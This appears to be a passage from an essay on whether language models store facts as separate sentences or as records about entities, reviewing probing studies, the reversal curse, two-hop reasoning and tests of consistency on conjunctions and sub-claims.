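Answering a question such as "Who is the mother of the wife of *x*?" requires facts about two people. The record for *x* names his wife, and her record names her mother. Ravfogel and colleagues describe three ways to answer questions with *k* such steps. The table shows how the size of each network grows.

| Method | Layers | Length of vectors | Width of MLP |
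|---|---|---|---|
| Look up each step in a key-value memory | *k* | *k* + log *N* + log *R* | *NR* |
| Store the answer to every chain in the subject's vector | *k* | *R*ᵏ log *N* + *k* | *R*ᵏ log *N* |
| Write out each intermediate answer | 1 | *R* log *N* + *k* | *R* log *N* |

With a million people and ten relations, a model needs vectors of about 20,000 numbers to store every three-step chain, but only 232 numbers if it writes out the intermediate answers. Once the model has written the name of a man's wife, that name becomes part of its input, and the model can retrieve her vector as it retrieved his. In experiments with 2,048 subjects, networks that wrote out their steps were almost always right, even with four steps and 16 relations, while networks that answered immediately did much worse as the number of steps and relations increased.

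Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a lower limit for networks that answer immediately. If each token's vector contains *D* bits of information, the attention and MLP weights must contain at least max(*B*₁, *B*₂) − *RD* bits, where

*B*₁ = (*R* − 1)*N* log₂(*N*/*e*) − *ND*

*B*₂ = ⌊*N*/(2*R*²ᵏ)⌋ · [*R*ᵏ(log₂ *N* − 1) − *D*]

*B*₁ reflects that any information the vectors lack has to be somewhere else. With a million people and ten relations, the facts take up at least 166 bits per person. *B*₂, which concerns the chains that start from each person, is quite weak. With two steps and 1,000 bits per vector, the limit is only about 35,000 bits, far less than the weights of even a small language model contain. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge a gap between the limit and their designs when vectors are of medium size. So the proof doesn't show that a large model must write out its steps. The model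 could instead look up the wife in its later layers, as the key-value design does.

### From one layer to large models

In these small networks, each subject is a single token with its own vector. The name "Marie Curie" has no such vector in most language models, because its tokens also occur in other names. A large model has to build a vector for her in its early layers, using weights that it also uses for other people. It might therefore have a record of her in its activations without having one in its weights. Real facts are also less random than the ones these small networks learn. Someone born in Warsaw probably speaks Polish, and a model can save space by storing what such facts have in common.

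Ravfogel and colleagues ran a preliminary test on five pretrained models, the largest with about 14 billion parameters. For each relation, they trained a linear probe on the vector at the end of a subject's name and tested it on other subjects. They scored the probe by averaging 1 divided by the rank it gave the right answer, so a perfect score is 1. At the best layer, the average score was 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films. For people, it was already 0.44 before the first layer.

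A name alone can suggest the answer to some questions, such as what language a person speaks. In a test on facts from Wikipedia, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, put the right answer first for 86 percent of questions about language but only 35 percent of those about birthplace. That weakens the case for complete records, although the rise after the first layer shows that the model adds information to the name. Unlike the experiments on small networks, these tests don't show that the models use what the probes detect. How much information a model adds to the name also depends on its training text.

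How a model splits names into tokens also seems to matter. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small transformer on ordinary sentences with one token per word, a linear map could recover 71 percent of the answers from the vectors for the names. With one token for each whole name, it could recover over 97 percent.

### Several routes to the same fact

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg's *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) is the most detailed study of recall in larger models. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". To see when the model had finished processing her name, they took the vector at her name from one layer, kept it unchanged in all the layers above, and found the earliest layer at which the model still answered "German".

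They then looked for layers the model could do without. They passed Merkel's vector through only selected layers and used vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates at the others. If the model still answered "German", it hadn't needed the layers they left out. They called the remaining layers a "path".

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer at which processing of the name could stop (average) | 4.6 | 8.0 |
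| Steps in the path, counting the initial vector (average) | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skipped at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Steps in the second path (average) | 9.5 | 10.5 |

For most facts, no single layer retrieved the answer, and the model could reach it by more than one path. In about a third of prompts, combining the beginning of one path with the end of the other also produced the answer. Hochman and colleagues conclude that the usual picture of facts stored in particular MLP layers is misleading. They suggest that this may also explain why the best place to edit a fact is often not where causal tracing locates it.

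Their results count against any view on which a fact has one location, whether as a sentence or as part of a record. They are less of a problem for versions of those views that allow more than one. Bendaña and Mandelbaum allow for several copies of a belief in different fragments, and the weights for a record could be spread over many layers. It is also unclear whether the models use the second path in normal operation, since the researchers found it only by interfering with the vectors and admit that it might be an unused by-product of training.

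Two other findings are harder to reconcile with the idea that the model completes a record before reading it. When Hochman and colleagues supplied the finished vector only to the layers above the end of the path, Llama failed to give the right answer in 44.5 percent of cases and Qwen in 56 percent. Other positions in the prompt evidently needed information from the name in earlier layers too. The researchers also looked along each path for a vector that identified the entity well enough for the model to write out its full name. They found one in only 12.9 percent of Llama's main paths and 9.1 percent of Qwen's. The models could apparently retrieve a property of Merkel without first reaching a state that clearly stood for her, though the method may have missed some of these states.

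A more direct test would compare paths for different facts about one person. If a model loads a whole record at once, Merkel's mother tongue and her birthplace should become available through the same layers. If it has a separate entry for each fact, the two paths needn't be more alike than paths for facts about two different people. Hochman and colleagues found that different relations tended to use different layers, which fits separate entries better. But they compared averages for each relation rather than facts about the same entity, and the differences in path length were inconsistent between the two models.

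The model may also retrieve a fact after it has read the name. Hochman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the relation came after the entity, as in "Marie Curie was born in". In those studies, models also added the answer at the relation's words and at the last position. Deeper layers did this by responding to the entity and the relation together, like a key-value memory with an entry for each pair. The same model could thus have "Warsaw" in its vector for Curie and a separate entry for her birthplace, so removing "Warsaw" from the vector might not change its answer.

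## How training text decides whether facts are pooled

The format in which a language model stores Marie Curie's birthplace depends on how the model learns and on the text it is trained on, not on a designer's choice. There is far too much text about a famous person to trace, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and trained small models from scratch on only their biographies.

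Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. A program picked the first five at random, so knowing one didn't help predict the others. The city of work was always where the employer had its headquarters. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born in Princeton on October 2, 1996, studied communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. Her biography had one sentence for each attribute, and the program chose the wording of each sentence from about 50 templates.

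Allen-Zhu and Li trained some models on a single biography of each person, repeated many times, and others on several biographies of each person that differed in wording, sentence order, or both. They then trained each model to answer questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested it on the other half, for whom the training text had included biographies but no questions.

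| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the attributes in a standard order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, in the standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Models trained on one biography per person, in the standard order, memorized the text well enough to predict the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99 percent of the time. Yet even a larger model trained on every biography 1,350 times couldn't answer the questions. Such a model can produce Anya's employer only as the continuation of one passage. That ability is too narrow to count as a belief, which has to work across many uses.

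### Attributes attached to a name

Allen-Zhu and Li used two kinds of probe to find out what had gone wrong. One kind read the model's vectors at six points in a biography, each just before an attribute. At the earliest point, the model has seen Anya's name but none of her attributes. If a probe can read her employer there, the model has retrieved it using only her name.

In models trained on one biography per person, the probe for the employer was right about 2 percent of the time, little better than guessing, until the word just before the employer, where it was almost always right. In models trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probes could identify nearly every attribute at the earliest point. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the one-biography models had learned something like a rule that whoever was born on October 2, 1996, and studied at MIT works for Meta.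 Anya's name was only part of a long cue, and a question with her name but not the rest of the cue didn't produce the answer.

The other kind of probe used only the person's full name, with no biography around it. Its accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on questions.

This comes close to a direct test of the two formats. If a model stored Anya's employer as a separate item, retrievable only from her name and the relation together, it should be able to answer a question about her employer, but a probe given only her name should fail. Allen-Zhu and Li found instead that the models that answered well were the ones in which a probe could recover the answers from a person's name alone, as it could if the model had a record for each person.

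The test is imperfect because the probes could make small changes to the vectors that represent the model's input words. Those changes may have steered the model towards the required attribute, much as a question does. The probes also read only activations, so the model's weights could still store Anya's employer and university separately.

The model tended not to store the city of work in a person's record. If a biography mentioned Meta before Menlo Park, the model linked Menlo Park to Meta rather than to Anya, and it answered questions about this attribute worst. This arrangement needs only one link from Meta to Menlo Park for all employees, but answering where Anya works then takes two steps.

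### Why variety helps

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, offer a mathematical explanation of why varied text ties facts to names. They analyse a one-layer transformer in which each token *s* in the text adds an amount *y*ₒₛ to the score of each possible answer *o*, and attention multiplies these amounts by a weight *z*ₛ. Leaving aside constants for the learning rates, they prove that

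*z*ₛ² − Σₒ *y*ₒₛ²

stays the same throughout training. The attention a token receives therefore grows with how sharply it separates some answers from others. If each person has only one biography, a phrase such as "studying until midnight every day" occurs with a limited set of answers, and the model comes to rely on it. With more biographies the phrase occurs with many more answers, so it loses attention and the name gains it.

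Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison in two ordinary small models, Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, using biographies of 120,000 invented people. After training on one biography per person, Pythia predicted the first token of an attribute correctly 96 percent of the time in its training text, but only 15 percent in newly worded biographies. After training on five biographies per person, it scored 95 percent on both.

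The one-layer model attaches each fact to a single token. "John" has its own links to fields of study, as does each surname, and the model adds the two sets of links together. It therefore stores neither a list of sentences nor a record for each person. Larger models first combine the tokens of a name into one vector, so it is unclear how much of this applies to them.

A person's facts can also become easier to retrieve when the training text includes varied biographies of other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added five varied biographies for each of 100,000 "celebrities" to the training text, and the later training included questions only about these celebrities. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent. General text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the added text had to be similar in form to the original biographies.

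This result has two explanations, with different consequences for storage. Allen-Zhu and Li's probes suggest that text about the celebrities taught the model to attach attributes to names in general, so that it did the same for everyone else. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, describe another way that training on questions about some people can make facts about others retrievable. In their model, the network stores a fact by way of the phrase that expressed it, such as "was born in" or "hails from". Training on questions then makes the question format trigger the same features as those phrases. This training has to cover enough of the phrases, but not every person.

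Suppose there are 50 phrases for stating a birthplace, and later training asks where 20 people were born. If the training text gave each of their birthplaces in one random phrase, the questions would cover about a third of the phrases on average. With five phrases each, they would cover about 88 percent. Facts stored through the remaining phrases would stay in the weights, but the model wouldn't retrieve them when asked. On this account, questions about celebrities could make a little-known person's birthplace retrievable even if the model had never built a record for that person. The probe results support the first explanation in Allen-Zhu and Li's models, though both processes could be at work.

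### The reversal curse

Varied wording does not help if every version of a fact mentions things in the same order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. They expressed each fact in 30 ways, always with the name before the description or always after it. After training with the description first, the largest version of GPT-3 gave the right name for a description 96.7 percent of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1 percent of the time. After training with the name first, it scored 50 percent in the trained direction and zero in reverse. When given a description, a model trained with the name first assigned the right name no more probability than a random one.

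The models could reverse a fact that was in the prompt, so the problem lies in what training stores. The problem also seemed to affect real facts. When Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name a celebrity's parent, it did so 79 percent of the time, but when they asked about those parents, it named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "A is B" is a loose label for such cases, because the reverse of "mother" is "son" or "daughter", and swapping only the names would produce a false statement.

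Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" changes the model's representation of A so that it contains information about B. Predicting B from A doesn't require the representation of B to contain anything about A. This would leave the fact in A's record but not in B's. But a model that stored the fact as a sentence it could find only from A's name would also fail to recall it from B's. The reversal curse, like GPT-4.1's one-sided marriages, therefore doesn't favour either format.

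Later work suggests that word order in the training text causes reversal failures. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models handled inverse relations well enough, and training on both orders largely removed the failures. Ordinary text doesn't state every fact in both orders, because most names and facts are rare. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that this is why the failures persist even after training on trillions of tokens. They reduced the failures by also training on text in reverse order, with names kept intact.

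A model can answer questions about a fact in both directions without storing the two directions as one fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied models trained to fill in hidden words, which can get reversals right. On Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, one such training method reached 86.4 percent accuracy and another 45 percent. Both fell to zero if training never hid the word that the reversed question asks for. The models' vector for a fact was far from the vector for its reverse, and a linear probe found no consistent step between the two that was distinguishable from a step to some other fact.

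Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store two entries. The evidence is suggestive, but they took the vectors just before the model answered. Because the two directions have different answers, some distance between the vectors would be expected even with a single entry. Two entries would also fit either format, since they could be two sentences or one entry in each person's record.

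Newer models still have more trouble with reversed questions than with direct ones. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions, two of them reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without written-out reasoning they couldn't recall 25 to 33 percent. Reversed questions were harder than direct ones, except when the models chose from a list of answers.

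Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models store the reversed fact but can't retrieve it. But the result would be the same if the models stored the fact in only one direction. A model may be able to state that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but not to name the band that played its first gig there. If "Oasis" is among the options, the model can start from that name and retrieve the fact in the direction it learned. Reasoning may help in a similar way, by letting the model propose candidates and check each one.

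### One person, two representations

*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) traces the reversal curse to a deeper difficulty with pooling facts. A person can be the subject of a sentence or the answer the model has to predict. The model represents the subject in its lower layers and the coming answer in its upper layers, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that the two representations of one person match. If they don't, predicting "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" as an answer would not give the model access to the record it retrieves when her name is the subject.

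To test this, Wang and Sun gave each invented person a single unique vector instead of a multi-token name. They trained standard transformers on both directions of many facts and one direction of others, then tested them on the missing directions. The models averaged between 0.81 and 0.98 on the rank-based score that Ravfogel and colleagues used, where 1 is perfect. When people had two-token names and shared those tokens with others, standard models got no reversals right.

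Shared tokens cause a second problem, which Wang and Sun call entanglement. Suppose two people's names activate the units of an MLP layer in patterns α and β, and the vectors for the people are *a* and *b*. One step of training at rate η then changes *a* by

Δ*a* = −η‖α‖² ∂*L*/∂*a* − η(α · β) ∂*L*/∂*b*

where *L* measures the model's error. The first term is the correction that *a* needs. The second is a correction meant for *b*, and it vanishes only if the two patterns don't overlap. A fact about Marie Curie could thus alter what the model has stored about Irène Joliot-Curie simply because their names are similar.

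Wang and Sun got reversals to work from names by making the model predict a representation of the person instead of the next word. Adding a memory layer that kept similar names apart improved the results further. These designs depended on knowing in advance where the model represents people, and the memory layer assumed one name per person, so a model built this way would struggle to pool facts about "Marie Curie" and "Maria Skłodowska". Ma, Huang and colleagues kept the ordinary architecture and changed only the training data in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026). This raised a one-billion-parameter model's rate of correct reversals from almost zero to 50 percent.

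### Facts from separate documents

If a model has a record for each person, it should be able to use one record to find another. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this with invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 such pairs of facts, with 30 wordings of each question and answer. For 450 of the pairs, the training also included a question that combined the two facts, such as where Russ's spouse was born. They then tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243 pairs.

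| How the model learned the facts | How it answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate documents | Immediately | No better than chance |
| Separate documents | After writing out the steps | Mostly correct |
| Same document | Immediately | Sometimes correct |
| One invented fact, one from original training | Immediately | About 20% correct |

The models had learned both facts, as their written-out reasoning showed, but they couldn't combine them in a single pass. Llama still couldn't do so after being trained to store the marriages in its lower layers and the birthplaces in higher ones, so that it could look them up in the right order. Putting both facts in the same document did help, but Balesni and colleagues note that Russ and Showing then occur in one text, so the model may have learned a direct link between them. Such a link would be another separate item that bypasses Hay's record.

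The last row of the table gives clearer evidence that models can combine facts internally. After learning that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, Llama could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language without writing out any steps first. Its accuracy was less than a third of what its knowledge would have allowed, since it answered about 65 percent of the questions correctly when asked about the real things directly.

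Balesni and colleagues suspect that the failures come from how the model represents the entity in the middle. When the model learns whom Russ married, it learns to represent Hay as an answer, but to find where she was born, it needs to represent her as a starting point. Writing out her name lets it do so. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) found the same contrast in a simpler setting. When tested on people whose facts they had never combined in training, small transformers combined the facts every time if they wrote out the steps, and never if they answered immediately.

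Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked inside an eight-layer transformer as it learned to combine facts. Two different facts could lead to the same intermediate entity, as "Russ's spouse" and "the eldest daughter of the mayor" might both lead to Hay. At layer 5, they replaced the vector produced by one route with the vector from the other. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later, the answer stayed correct after the swap, and at about the same time the model began to answer new questions that required combining facts. The model had gradually learned to represent an entity the same way whichever fact led to it, which a shared record would require.

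Even then, the model could take the second step only with facts that had served as second steps during training. It had stored the other facts in a form that its lower layers could use when the name was in the text, but its upper layers could not. When Zhang and colleagues made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so that the text passed through the same layers twice, the model could take the second step with all the facts. The ordinary network apparently needed a second copy of a fact to use it in its upper layers, which is hard to reconcile with a single record that serves every purpose.

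### True and false links

Models sometimes connect facts about one person without writing out the steps. A model that learns that Raul lives in Paris may say that he speaks French if its training text describes other people in Paris who do. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the model uses links from training that are not in the prompt. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2025) shows that the same process also creates false beliefs.

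Huang and colleagues trained five models on invented people, each of whom had one of five facts, such as living in Paris. A fifth of the people also had a matching second fact. In one version the match was real, as with cities and languages. In others it was arbitrary, such as people from one country all using the same programming language. The models then had to predict the second fact for everyone else, and the researchers ranked the correct answer among all the candidates, with 0 as the top rank. The correct answer's average rank was between 0.00 and 0.13 for real matches and between 0.15 and 4.55 for arbitrary ones.

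A model that had learned only the type of answer, such as a language, would average 2 with five candidates of that type. Most of the arbitrary matches did better than that, but Qwen-2-7B learned two of them poorly or not at all. The models therefore did learn false links, but less reliably than true ones, probably because the true ones agree with what the models had already learned. They could pick up links from as few as four people for each match.

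Huang and colleagues attribute the effect to the kind of solution that training favours. They show that training a one-layer transformer tends to produce weights with a small nuclear norm, a measure that is low when a few shared patterns can account for the whole table of weights.

| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | *x* |

Training sets every number except *x*. The nuclear norm of this table is 2.24 if *x* is 0 and 2, its minimum, if *x* is 1. The solution with the lowest norm therefore treats Raul like Alice and uses one pattern for everybody in Paris. If the second column were "programs in Java", the arithmetic would be the same, and the model would store the belief that Raul programs in Java, for which there is no evidence. In the theory, whether this happens depends on the share of people for whom the training text gives both facts.

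Raul shares a pattern of this kind with everyone in Paris, as we would expect on the third view, so it belongs neither to a sentence about him nor to a record of him alone. Such patterns also make pooled answers harder to use as evidence for records. If a model learns one new fact about a person and then changes its answer to another question about them, it may have used a record, or it may have applied a pattern it learned from facts about other people.

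### Familiar and obscure subjects

These experiments suggest that how a model stores a fact may depend on how often, and in how many different ways, the fact appears in the training text. If the text describes someone's life in many wordings and orders, the model is likely to have something like a record of that person, at least in the activations that follow the name. A fact that appears in only one passage may be stored as part of that passage. Frequency alone isn't enough to create a record, since training on the same biography 1,350 times helped very little. Varied text about other people can also help the model form a record of someone who is rarely mentioned.

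The results from Wikipedia fit this picture. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models had encoded obscure facts only a few percentage points less often than popular ones. When the models had to answer questions without the original passage, the gap often exceeded 25 points. Reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that the models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and it helped most with obscure facts and reversed questions. This evidence about format is indirect, because an obscure fact might be stored as its own item that is merely hard to find. A more direct test would check whether, in one large model, the names of obscure people bring up as many of their encoded properties as the names of famous people do.

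## What answers to conjunctions, sub-claims and paraphrases show

Outside researchers can't inspect the weights of most of the strongest models, but they can ask them questions. If a model accepts that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, they can then ask whether she was born in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes, whether she was born in Poland, and where Maria Skłodowska was born. Storing beliefs as sentences and storing them as records differ in whether the model would answer these questions from the stored item it has already used or from another one.

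### What each format predicts

Suppose a model answers only from what it has stored, without working anything out. If it stores beliefs as separate sentences, it can accept a conjunction but reject one of the conjuncts, or accept both conjuncts but reject the conjunction, because the conjunction and each conjunct have their own entries. If it stores beliefs as records about entities, its answers should agree.

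The sub-claim "Curie was born in Poland" follows from "Curie was born in Warsaw, Poland". A model that stores separate sentences could have the longer claim stored but not the shorter one. A model that stores records needs only one entry for both claims, provided the entry includes the country. If the entry contains only "Warsaw", the model also needs its record for Warsaw, and a failure in that record would not be evidence about its record for Curie.

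A paraphrase can reword the relation, as in "Which city does Curie come from?", or rename the entity, as in "Where was Maria Skłodowska born?" Rewording mainly tests whether the model recognises the relation, which it has to do under either format. Renaming distinguishes the formats better, because a new name should retrieve all the facts about Curie or none if one record holds them, but might retrieve her birthplace and not her prizes if each stored sentence has its own copy of her name.

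If neither format fits, answers should depend on how closely a question resembles the model's training text. They would gradually become less consistent as the wording became less familiar, and a mistake about Curie would tend to spread to similar questions about other chemists. Sub-claims about places might be an exception, since a model with something like a map could use it for both the original claim and its sub-claims.

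| Question | Separate sentences | Entity record | Neither format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | Can disagree with its conjuncts | Agrees with its conjuncts | Depends on how familiar the combination is |
| Entailed sub-claim | Can disagree with the original claim | Agrees if one entry covers both | Agrees if the model reads both from a map; otherwise depends on familiarity |
| Reworded relation | Can retrieve a different item | Retrieves the same entry if the model recognises the relation | Becomes less reliable as the wording becomes less familiar |
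| Renamed entity | Some facts can carry over without others | All facts carry over, or none | Works better for names that occur in similar contexts |

### Answers that a model works out

Models do make inferences in practice, and defenders of sentence storage would point out that a model can join separately stored facts when a question requires it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), a study of probes for truth, notes that to judge a conjunction, a model has to judge whether each part is true, interpret the word "and", and combine the two judgments. A model with an entity record has to do much the same if it reads only one property at a time, as in the design by Ravfogel and colleagues. A model that answers consistently may therefore just be good at combining facts, so its answers don't show how it stores them.

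A program outside the model can make its answers more consistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that asked GPT-4o mini a forecasting question and several logically related ones, then adjusted the probabilities to fit together better. The forecasts became more consistent on the relationships that the program adjusted for, without any change to the model's weights. They did not reliably become more accurate, or more consistent in other ways.

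Inconsistent answers don't necessarily show how a model stores facts, because it can retrieve both facts correctly and combine them badly. To check, researchers can put the facts in the prompt and repeat the question. If the model makes just as many mistakes, storage is probably not the cause. Requiring an immediate answer also helps, because the model then can't combine the facts in writing, though it may still combine them within a single forward pass.

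### How probable a conjunction can be

Models are often unsure of what they tell us, so a fair test has to allow for degrees of confidence. Whatever A and B are about, the probability of their conjunction has to lie within these limits:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.8. Out of 100 equally likely cases, A is false in 10 and B is false in 20. If those cases never overlap, both claims are true in the other 70. If B is false in every case where A is false, both are true in 80. The model's probability for the conjunction should therefore be between 0.7 and 0.8. If A and B are independent, it should be 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.

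The limits on a conjunction's probability become much wider with more claims. For twenty claims at 0.95 each, the probability could be anywhere from 0, if the 5 percent chances of error never overlap, to 0.95, if they overlap completely. If the claims are independent, it is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so a model that is 95 percent sure of each claim should think it likely that at least one is wrong. It can consistently accept every claim and reject the conjunction of all twenty. But accepting the conjunction while rejecting one of the claims is always a mistake, and so is giving "born in Poland" a lower probability than "born in Warsaw, Poland".

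The gap between the right answer and 0.36 depends on what the model is unsure about. Suppose all twenty facts concern one chemist, and the model's only doubt is whether it has confused her with somebody else. Then the facts are either all right or all wrong, so their conjunction is 95 percent probable, the same as each fact alone. This kind of doubt would be more common in a model that keeps one record for each person, so the correct way to combine a model's confidence in several facts may depend on how the model stores them.

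### Tests with probabilities

Paleka and colleagues used these limits to test models on events that took place after their training data ended. They asked about each event separately, then about combinations such as both events happening. To measure how badly the answers conflicted, they calculated how much money a bettor could be certain of making by trading against the model's probabilities in a simulated market. If a model gives an event the probability *p* and gives the opposite outcome *q*, the guaranteed profit is

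*V* = −2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

The profit is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. When they are 0.5 and 0.6, it is about 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues set for a violation in all their tests. The table shows how often o1-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024, reached this threshold. Each row covers 200 sets of questions from prediction markets and 300 based on news articles.

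| Relationship tested | Prediction markets | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| A conjunction and its conjuncts | 24% | 23% |
| A claim and something it entails | 27% | 18% |
| Two wordings of one claim | 56% | 53% |
| A claim and its negation | 58% | 52% |

Paraphrases are a stricter test of consistency than conjunctions, so o1-mini's results don't show that it had more difficulty with paraphrases. Two wordings of one claim must receive the same probability, while the probability of a conjunction only has to fall within a range. If two events each have a probability of 0.5, any answer from 0 to 0.5 is acceptable for both happening. The events were also still in the future for the model, so it had no stored answer to retrieve and had to come up with each probability.

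More recent models do better with conjunctions. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) gave 50 conjunctions to five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3. The models rated a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts in 0 to 10 percent of cases. This test was easier, though, because it checked only the upper limit on a conjunction's probability. A model that lowered its estimate whenever it saw the word "and" would pass, even if it gave the conjunction of our two claims at 0.9 and 0.8 a probability of 0.3. The same models did much worse when the evidence for an outcome grew stronger or weaker in steps, moving their estimates in the wrong direction in 27 to 47 percent of cases.

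Much of the inconsistency in such tests may arise when a model turns what it has stored into a number. Cho and Koshiyama also asked 16 models how likely a person was to succeed at something and, separately, how likely the same person was to fail. The two answers should add up to 100 percent, but every model's total was too high or too low. On average, GPT-5.4's answers added up to 110 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6's to about 92 percent. When the scenario stated the probability, every model repeated it and the discrepancy disappeared.

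Consistency also tends to improve with model size. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models with up to 14 billion parameters changed their probabilities correctly given new evidence. For example, someone who says they like reading social observers is more likely to name Jane Austen as their favourite author. The paper compared each change with the change that Bayes' theorem requires, given the model's own probabilities for the evidence. The correlation was 0.48 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.74 in a Qwen model about a hundred times larger. The evidence was in the prompt, so the larger models were better at using active beliefs. Their answers about conjunctions could improve for the same reason, without any change in how they store facts.

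### Tests with yes-or-no questions

The best-known conjunction test is the Linda problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. People read a description of Linda and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second option because it fits the description better, although it can't be more probable than the first.

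A model can get the Linda problem right because it has learned that problem's answer. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on an original and an edited version of a similar task, with 500 responses to each. Jev was always right on the original version and always wrong on the edited one. The order of the options affected its confidence but never its choice. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1, given an altered version of the problem, recognised the famous original and solved that instead. In both cases the model seems to store something like a separate item for the puzzle's answer, which it can retrieve without applying the general rule.

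Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) avoided famous puzzles by generating simple premises about invented people in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. In one task, they told the models that Savir and Ashwin would probably be at a party, then asked whether Savir would probably be there, which must be true. The 29 models answered yes 85 percent of the time on average when the question was about the first person named, and 89 percent when it was about the second. GPT-5.4-mini answered yes only 23 percent of the time for the first person and 66 percent for the second.

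A model can thus deny one part of a conjunction stated in its prompt. Because the conjunction was in the prompt, this failure doesn't show how the model stores facts in its weights, although it looks like sentence storage. GPT-5.4-mini also tended to answer "no" throughout the benchmark, which explains some of its errors but not the difference between the two names.

Other models leaned towards "yes". Qwen3 0.6B accepted nearly every part of a true conjunction, but it also accepted every conjunction that did not follow from its premises. Testing it only on true claims would have made it look consistent. To reveal this kind of bias, Hasan and colleagues scored each model separately on questions where the right answer was "yes" and questions where it was "no", and took the lower score. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The researchers had turned off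 written reasoning where they could, so the models might have done better with it on.

Some fact-checking tests give models facts from a knowledge graph, a database of subject-relation-attribute triples, and ask about claims that use "and", "or" and "not". Models are inconsistent on these too, especially when the claims are complex, but further training on such questions improves their answers substantially. Because the facts are again in the prompt, the improvement shows that models can learn to combine facts better, but it doesn't show how they store them.

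### Sub-claims

Early work on sub-claims tested whether language models were consistent enough to have beliefs. BeliefBank (Nora Kassner and others, 2021) checked whether a model's answers contradicted each other, and improved them by adding relevant information to the prompt. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) used pairs of claims such as "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain". Its models had about 100 million parameters, tiny by today's standards, and gave mixed results.

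The viper example also shows why such pairs are poor tests of storage format. Inferring "has a brain" from "vertebrate" requires a general fact about vertebrates. A model with a perfect record for vipers could therefore fail because its record for vertebrates doesn't include having a brain, or because it doesn't combine the two records. A test of a single record should use a sub-claim that follows from the original claim without other facts. For example, if a model answers that Curie won two Nobel Prizes, one can then ask whether she won at least one.

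Asking several related questions can reveal contradictions that a single question would miss. *Reasoning about concepts with LLMs* (2024) used a knowledge graph to generate clusters of yes-or-no questions, where every question in a cluster should have the same answer. A model that wrongly answers "no" to a whole cluster may just lack the knowledge, but one that answers "yes" to every question except one has contradicted itself. If a model stores its beliefs as records about entities, more of its errors should span whole clusters, although this would also be true of a model that had never learned about the subject.

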